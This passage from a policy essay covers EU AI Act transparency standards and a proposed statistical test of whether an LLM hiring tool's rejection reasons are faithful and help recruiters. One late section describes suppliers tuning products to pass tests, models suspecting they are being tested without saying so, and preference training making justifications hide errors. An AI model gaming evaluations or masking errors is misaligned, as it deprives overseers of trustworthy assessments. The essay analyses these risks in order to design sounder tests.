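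The scope of Part 2 refers to neither of the obvious international sources on transparency, the taxonomy in ISO/IEC 12792 and the vocabulary in TS 6254. JTC 21 would need to be especially careful when borrowing from TS 6254, because that document's definition of an explanation includes justifications. If JTC 21 copied the definition unchanged into a harmonised standard, the software company could gain a presumption of conformity by giving a plausible sentence about team experience.

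### Who writes the drafts

About 200 people from 22 countries attended JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025, according to ETUC. National standards bodies appoint the experts, many of whom work for companies that will have to follow the standards.

Estimates of the committee's makeup differ. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify the members itself. *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that academics made up 16% of the group's sample and civil society 9%. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

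These figures conflict less than they appear to, because the second includes public authorities and "independents", a label that a consultant with industry clients might choose. Outsiders cannot check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission can see which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, and all four follow JTC 21. The small-business group leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The consumer group, ANEC, has experts in every working group, while the environmental group mostly observes. EU grants help pay for their work on standards of all kinds, averaging about €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, the trade union group. Other civil society groups also take part,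 including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. Equinet and ETUC probably come closest to representing the rejected applicant.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. It relied on two Court of Justice judgments. The Court held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

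The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It said that drafts and minutes therefore have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules exclude people with conflicts of interest and so would keep out the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs.

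That last argument addresses only part of the complaint, because the committee could let a model developer's engineer take part and still tell the public who employs her.

CEN and CENELEC pointed to their internal rules, under which working documents should stay within the bodies cooperating on the work. Under their code of conduct, participants also may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The two organisations stressed that the public enquiry is open to all and that they have done more than usual for AI, with a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

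The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. She wrote in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission has to require more openness.

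Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the official summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

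The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on suggestions. If the Commission does act, the change may come too late for Part 2, which has been in preparation, under more than one number, for more than two and a half years.

### Why general-purpose models have a code instead

None of these drafts was written in response to a request for standards on the language model inside the recruitment product. The Act treats general-purpose models separately, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. Their developers' duties began in August 2025, far too soon for JTC 21's slow process to produce a standard. The Act therefore lets developers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists.

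The Commission describes the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the Parliament's research service points out that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. A developer that signs the code has a recognised way to show compliance, but less legal certainty than one that follows a cited standard.

This division is awkward for the software company. Part 2 may one day require it to give recruiters information that explains a score, while the model's developer is subject to a different document with different readers.

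## How a testable explanation requirement could be written

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC *Directives* allows a requirement in a standard only if someone can verify it objectively, and it excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. The AI Act's wording would fail this rule, because an assessor cannot measure whether a system is "sufficiently transparent" (Article 13) or an explanation "clear and meaningful" (Article 86). Courts can give such words a meaning case by case, but a software company needs to know whether its product conforms before selling it.

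### Eight points to settle

A requirement to explain has to settle at least eight points. If it leaves one open, a supplier can conform without explaining much.

| Point | What a supplier could do if the clause left it open |
|---|---|
| System covered | Test the bare language model, then sell it with a different prompt |
| Audience | Write for recruiters and send applicants nothing |
| Trigger | Explain only on request, although few applicants know that software ranked them |
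| Content | Return a weight for each of 3,000 tokens |
| Test of faithfulness | Offer any plausible sentence |
| Test of understanding | Ask readers whether they liked the explanation |
| Threshold | Publish a faithfulness rate of 20% and claim conformity |
| Evidence kept | Run several tests and report the best one |

The requirement should cover the whole product. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs, and it treats readiness for use as a property of the configured system, including its prompts, screening rules and permissions. The models were generally better at telling stronger from weaker qualifications when they scored candidates than when they only passed or failed them. When they compared two candidates, the order of presentation affected their choice. Their decisions often diverged from their stated reasons.

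Faithfulness and understanding need separate tests because an explanation can have one without the other. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, plausibility to readers and usefulness for a task, and argues that no single measure is enough for every application.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, go further by building both into the definition of an explanation. R6, one of their ten requirements for systems that explain themselves, is that an explanation must be correct and measurably help its audience understand. An ISO/IEC justification that influenced nothing would presumably no longer count. But their condition for correctness, R5, is that the explanation can be deduced from provably correct models of the system and its context. This is feasible for their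 example of a smart coffee machine, where an order fails because the machine is still cleaning itself. Nobody has a provably correct model of how a language model ranks CVs, so R5 would rule out every explanation of the applicant's 41st place. A requirement for language models therefore has to use a measured error rate instead of proof.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause for the recruitment product is only an illustration. No standards body has proposed it, and a committee could choose other numbers.

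> 1. This clause applies to the product as employers use it, including the model version, the prompt, the text extractor and any retrieved documents.
> 2. For every applicant below the shortlist, the product shall write a reason in plain language, show it to the recruiter with the ranking and send it to the applicant with the rejection.
> 3. The reason shall name no more than four factors.
> 4. An independent assessor shall change one factor at a time in applications that the provider has not seen, and shall average ten runs of each version. For each factor, the assessor shall collect at least 100 cases in which the change moved the application by ten places or more and an irrelevant edit of the same length did not. The reason shall name the factor in a large enough share of these cases that the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval for that share is at least 70%.
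> 5. The assessor shall test recruiters and lay readers separately, with and without the reasons. Seeing the reasons shall not reduce either the share of wrong rankings they detect or the share of right rankings they accept by more than ten percentage points.
> 6. The assessor shall repeat the tests before the provider changes any component listed in item 1.
> 7. The assessor shall keep the test applications, outputs, reading rules and results of every attempt for three years after the tested version was last in use.

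The limit of four factors follows the American commentary on credit notices. Without this limit, a product could pass item 4 by listing everything in the CV. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. Item 4 tests only for incomplete explanations. A committee could add a test for unsound ones that removes each cited factor and counts how often the ranking stays the same. This test would sometimes penalise a true reason, because an unchanged ranking does not prove that the factor had no influence.

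Item 4 includes an irrelevant edit because almost any edit can disturb a model. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested small open models on quiz questions that had several possible answers, such as films, and gave a short profile of each answer. The models chose one and said what a rejected profile lacked. Rastogi then added the missing fact to that profile or, as a control, an unrelated sentence of similar length. In one of three versions of the experiment, the missing fact clearly moved the choice more than the control did, with an odds ratio of 3.6. The strongest result, however, was that the unrelated sentence drew the models towards the profile they had criticised more than towards one they had not mentioned. Without a control, some of this effect would have looked like evidence that the stated reason was true.

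The assessor also needs fixed rules for reading the outputs. For the recruitment product, the rules would have to specify whether "limited recent experience" counts as naming a career break. In 17.1% of the responses clear enough to judge, one of Rastogi's rules for extracting the model's choice returned the option the model had just rejected. If Rastogi had not caught the error, the paper would have reported six significant results instead of four. In Young's experiment with exam questions, a different way of reading the same texts nearly doubled the rate for one type of hint, so the choice of reading rules could matter more than the threshold.

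### Who passes

Suppose that adding a career break moved the ranking in 100 test cases, and that the reason named the break in 80 of them. The measured rate is 80%, but another 100 cases might have given 75% or 85%. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true rates that fit the result. With a measured rate $\hat p$, $n$ cases and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

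For 80 out of 100, this gives about 71% to 87%. The same measured rate can pass or fail depending on the number of cases:

| Cases | Reason names the factor | 95% interval | Threshold of 70% | Threshold of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | Fail | Fail |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | Pass | Fail |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | Pass | Pass |

A small test can also fail a good product. To pass item 4 with 100 cases, a product must name the factor in at least 79, and one with a true rate of 80% would fall short about a third of the time. With 400 cases, the same product would need 298 and would almost always pass. The clause should let suppliers choose a larger test, as long as they choose before seeing any results.

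A simpler rule, that the measured rate must be at least 80%, would help weak suppliers instead. A product with a true rate of 75% has about a 15% chance of passing a 100-case test under this rule. If its supplier could try four times and report only the best result, the chance would be nearly half, which is why item 7 covers every attempt.

Combining factors can also hide a problem. If the reasons included a career break in all of 50 cases but the applicant's gender in only 30 of 50, the combined rate would still be 80%. The rate for gender alone would be 60%, with an interval of 46% to 72%, and would fail.

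No formula can determine whether 70% is enough. If a career break lowered the rankings of 30 of the 110 rejected applicants, a product with a rate of 80% would omit the break from about six of those 30 applicants' rejection letters. A committee that could not agree on one figure could define graded levels, as IEEE 7001 does, and let the purchaser or a regulator choose among them.

### After an update

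The result applies only to the version the assessor tested. If the developer replaces "hr-model-2026-10-14" and the new model names the career break in 70 of 100 cases, the lower limit drops to 60% and the product fails, although nothing on the recruiter's screen has changed.

Several standards experts interviewed for Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* raised this problem. Language models change constantly, so a certificate might lose its value soon after it is issued. The experts suggested that certifying the organisation may be better. An organisational certificate could usefully confirm that the software company always retests, but it would not certify the particular version that gave the applicant her reason.

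Repeating everything after each small prompt edit would be excessive, so a committee could let the assessor rerun only item 4 after a prompt change and require the test with human readers when the model changes. Cutting the number of cases would be a worse way to reduce the work. Even with 100 cases per version, the margin of error on the difference between 80% and 70% is about 12 points, so a smaller test could easily miss a real decline.

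### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Item 5 would be unnecessary if people reliably made better decisions with an explanation. Recent experiments give mixed results.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the recruitment product. In it, 752 people acted as hiring managers and judged 40 candidates, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. For the last 20 candidates, participants also saw a personality fit rating that they knew the AI did not have. In these cases, participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw only its recommendation, 81.3% if they also saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% if they saw long reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long.

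The task was artificial because a formula determined who should be hired, but the situation is common. A recruiter may know that a "shift supervisor" at the applicant's old firm led a team of twelve. Reading a fluent sentence about the applicant's limited experience could make the recruiter less likely to use that knowledge.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not check the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and maths problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

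| What participants saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Full reasoning text | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The pattern is plausible, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The differences in the middle column could all be chance. The increase in right answers accepted, from about 60% to 75% with the full reasoning, is less likely to be chance.

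Explanations helped in one experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty people, in four groups, answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test with an AI that was right 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer and explanation found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answer. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. In a separate experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles, and their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but left their accuracy about the same.

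A likely reason for the difference is that readers of a logic question have the whole argument in front of them and can check each step of the explanation against it. Recruiters can check only some claims this way. The CV shows whether the applicant led a team for one year, but not whether that lowered her ranking.

### From the experiments to item 5

These results suggest how to design the test. It should include many wrong rankings, because readers who trust everything look competent when the product is nearly always right. One group must see the rankings without reasons, for comparison. The test should not count readers' opinions of the explanation. In Palod's experiment, people rated the one-sided argument as helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it.

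To build the test set, an assessor could follow Roy and colleagues, who wrote CVs with known differences in qualifications and had 15 experts check the intended order. Swapping two rankings in such a set produces errors that everyone can agree are wrong.

A single accuracy figure would not be enough. In Palod's experiment, the one-sided argument raised overall accuracy from 53.8% to 58.3%, because people accepted many more right answers along with a few more wrong ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that gives errors more weight. They sort answers by whether the AI was right and whether the reader judged it correctly without a justification, then average the reader's accuracy with the justification over the four groups:

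$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac14\left(v_{\text{FP}}+v_{\text{TN}}+v_{\text{FN}}+v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

FP covers wrong answers that readers had accepted, and TN covers wrong answers they had rejected. FN covers right answers they had rejected, and TP covers right answers they had accepted. Recruiters who agreed with every ranking would score 0, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.5, however good the product was. If the reasons helped recruiters catch 30% of the errors they would otherwise have missed, and the other three figures were 70%, 60% and 96%, the score would be 0.64. The average is a good way to compare products, but it lets a gain in one group offset a loss in another, so Item 5 sets separate limits for wrong and right rankings.

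Zhu and colleagues also found a reason to expect failures. Nineteen students judged answers to maths problems correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. In tests with other language models as readers, training one small model on people's preferences made its errors harder to spot. Its justifications exposed 72% of the errors that readers had missed before that training, and 60% afterwards. The same could happen if the software company trained its product to write reasons that recruiters like.

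For a margin of error of ten points, each group has to judge about 200 wrong rankings. Each group needs at least twenty recruiters judging ten rankings each, because one recruiter's judgements tend to resemble each other.

One could instead ask readers to predict how the product would rank a changed application. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned over $50,000 and cited occupation as the main factor. When the researchers changed the person from White to Black and from never married to divorced, the model reversed its answer, so anyone who relied on the explanation would have predicted wrongly. Such a test measures faithfulness and understanding together, so a bad result does not show which was missing.

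Whether an explanation seems to work can depend on the measure used. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people which kinds of question a model often gets wrong. People became better at anticipating the model's errors, but the researchers saw no such improvement in the accuracy of people and model working together. For recruiters, a general warning that the product undervalues part-time work might be as useful as a reason for each ranking, but item 5 would not detect the warning's benefit.

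### Products tuned to the test

A supplier that knows the test will design its product to pass it. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions only then. A recruitment company could do something similar by instructing the model to mention every career break. The product would then score perfectly on career breaks but might still never mention gender.

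Item 4 makes this harder because the provider does not see the applications. The assessor should also keep some of the factors secret and change them between tests. The assessor could mix test applications with real ones too, since results from Anthropic's tools suggest that models sometimes suspect they are being tested without saying so in their output.

Some tuning would be welcome, because the surest way to stop a reason from omitting the career break is to stop the break from affecting the ranking. A product tuned this way might never produce the 100 cases that item 4 requires, so the clause would need an exception. If a factor moved fewer than, say, one application in 50, the assessor could report that finding instead of a rate.

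### Cost and trade secrets

The model calls are cheap. Suppose the assessor uses 400 applications and ten factors. Each application then has 12 versions: the original, one with an irrelevant edit, and one for each changed factor. Running each version ten times takes 400 × 12 × 10 = 48,000 model calls. At 3,000 input tokens per call and an assumed $3 per million tokens, this costs $432. Two people reading 1,000 reasons each, at one minute per reason, need about 33 hours in total. Factors with weaker effects would require more applications, because a change that alters the decision in only one in 20 applications yields 20 cases from 400.

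Palod and colleagues paid participants at most $5 for about 20 minutes. Recruiters, who have the right expertise, would expect more, and experts have to write and check the test applications. A small company might not be able to afford that second expense, but a testing body could spread it over many suppliers by maintaining one private collection of applications. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that more extensive documentation takes more time and money but can save both later. A company that already keeps full logs would have most of the evidence it needs to investigate a failed test.

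Trade secrets are a weaker objection to this clause than to many others. The assessor only needs to submit applications and read the results, so the company can keep its prompt secret and the developer can keep its parameters secret. The public would see which version was tested, the rates and their intervals. If someone disputed a result, a regulator could examine the prompt in confidence, as the Court of Justice envisaged for credit scoring.

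### Which document should contain the clause

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards, using bias in language models as a case study. They chose interviewees for variety, so their findings describe the range of opinion rather than how common each view is. Interviewees respected the international standards bodies but doubted that they could work fast enough, since an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. They also doubted that technical committees should settle questions of value. One said that a standard based on the American four-fifths rule, which compares groups' selection rates, would be illegal to apply in Britain.

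Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these bodies should standardise well-established "trailing-edge" matters and leave "leading-edge" test methods to faster organisations, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia. Deciding which document should contain the illustrative clause raises the same issue.

| Document | Advantage for this clause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Technical Specification | Can contain requirements while the subject is still developing | Takes up to three years and gives no presumption of conformity with EU law |
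| Full standard | Carries the most authority, and a harmonised European one gives that presumption | Needs broad agreement on measures that researchers still dispute |
| Sector profile of a documentation template | An employers' association could write one without waiting for a committee | Can make a developer report a test of its model but cannot make the product pass |
| Code of practice | Quick to write and revise | Commits only the companies that sign it |

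It is probably best to divide the clause into three parts. A Technical Specification could set out the eight points, the statistical rule, and the duties to retest and keep evidence, which depend little on the current generation of models. A safety institute or consortium could maintain the factors, applications and reading rules, and revise them every few months. A hiring profile or a regulator could set the threshold. The ISO/IEC guide to conformity assessment already treats requirements and test methods as separate kinds of content, so a committee would not find this division strange.

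This division also answers much of the objection that a standard would turn immature science into fixed rules. The objection is serious because the changed-factor test can miss any influence that nobody thought to change, and a better method may replace it. But the committee could adopt a better method without reopening the specification. ISO/IEC rules also require a review of each document before its "stability date", the end of the period for which the committee expects to leave it unchanged. According to JISC/JSA (2026), Japan's standards bodies, the review should consider whether the document has become outdated, and leads to a recommendation to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. A committee worried about the science could choose an early date.

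Waiting for the science to settle also has a drawback, because if Article 13 takes effect before a test exists, each supplier can decide for itself which explanations are sufficient.
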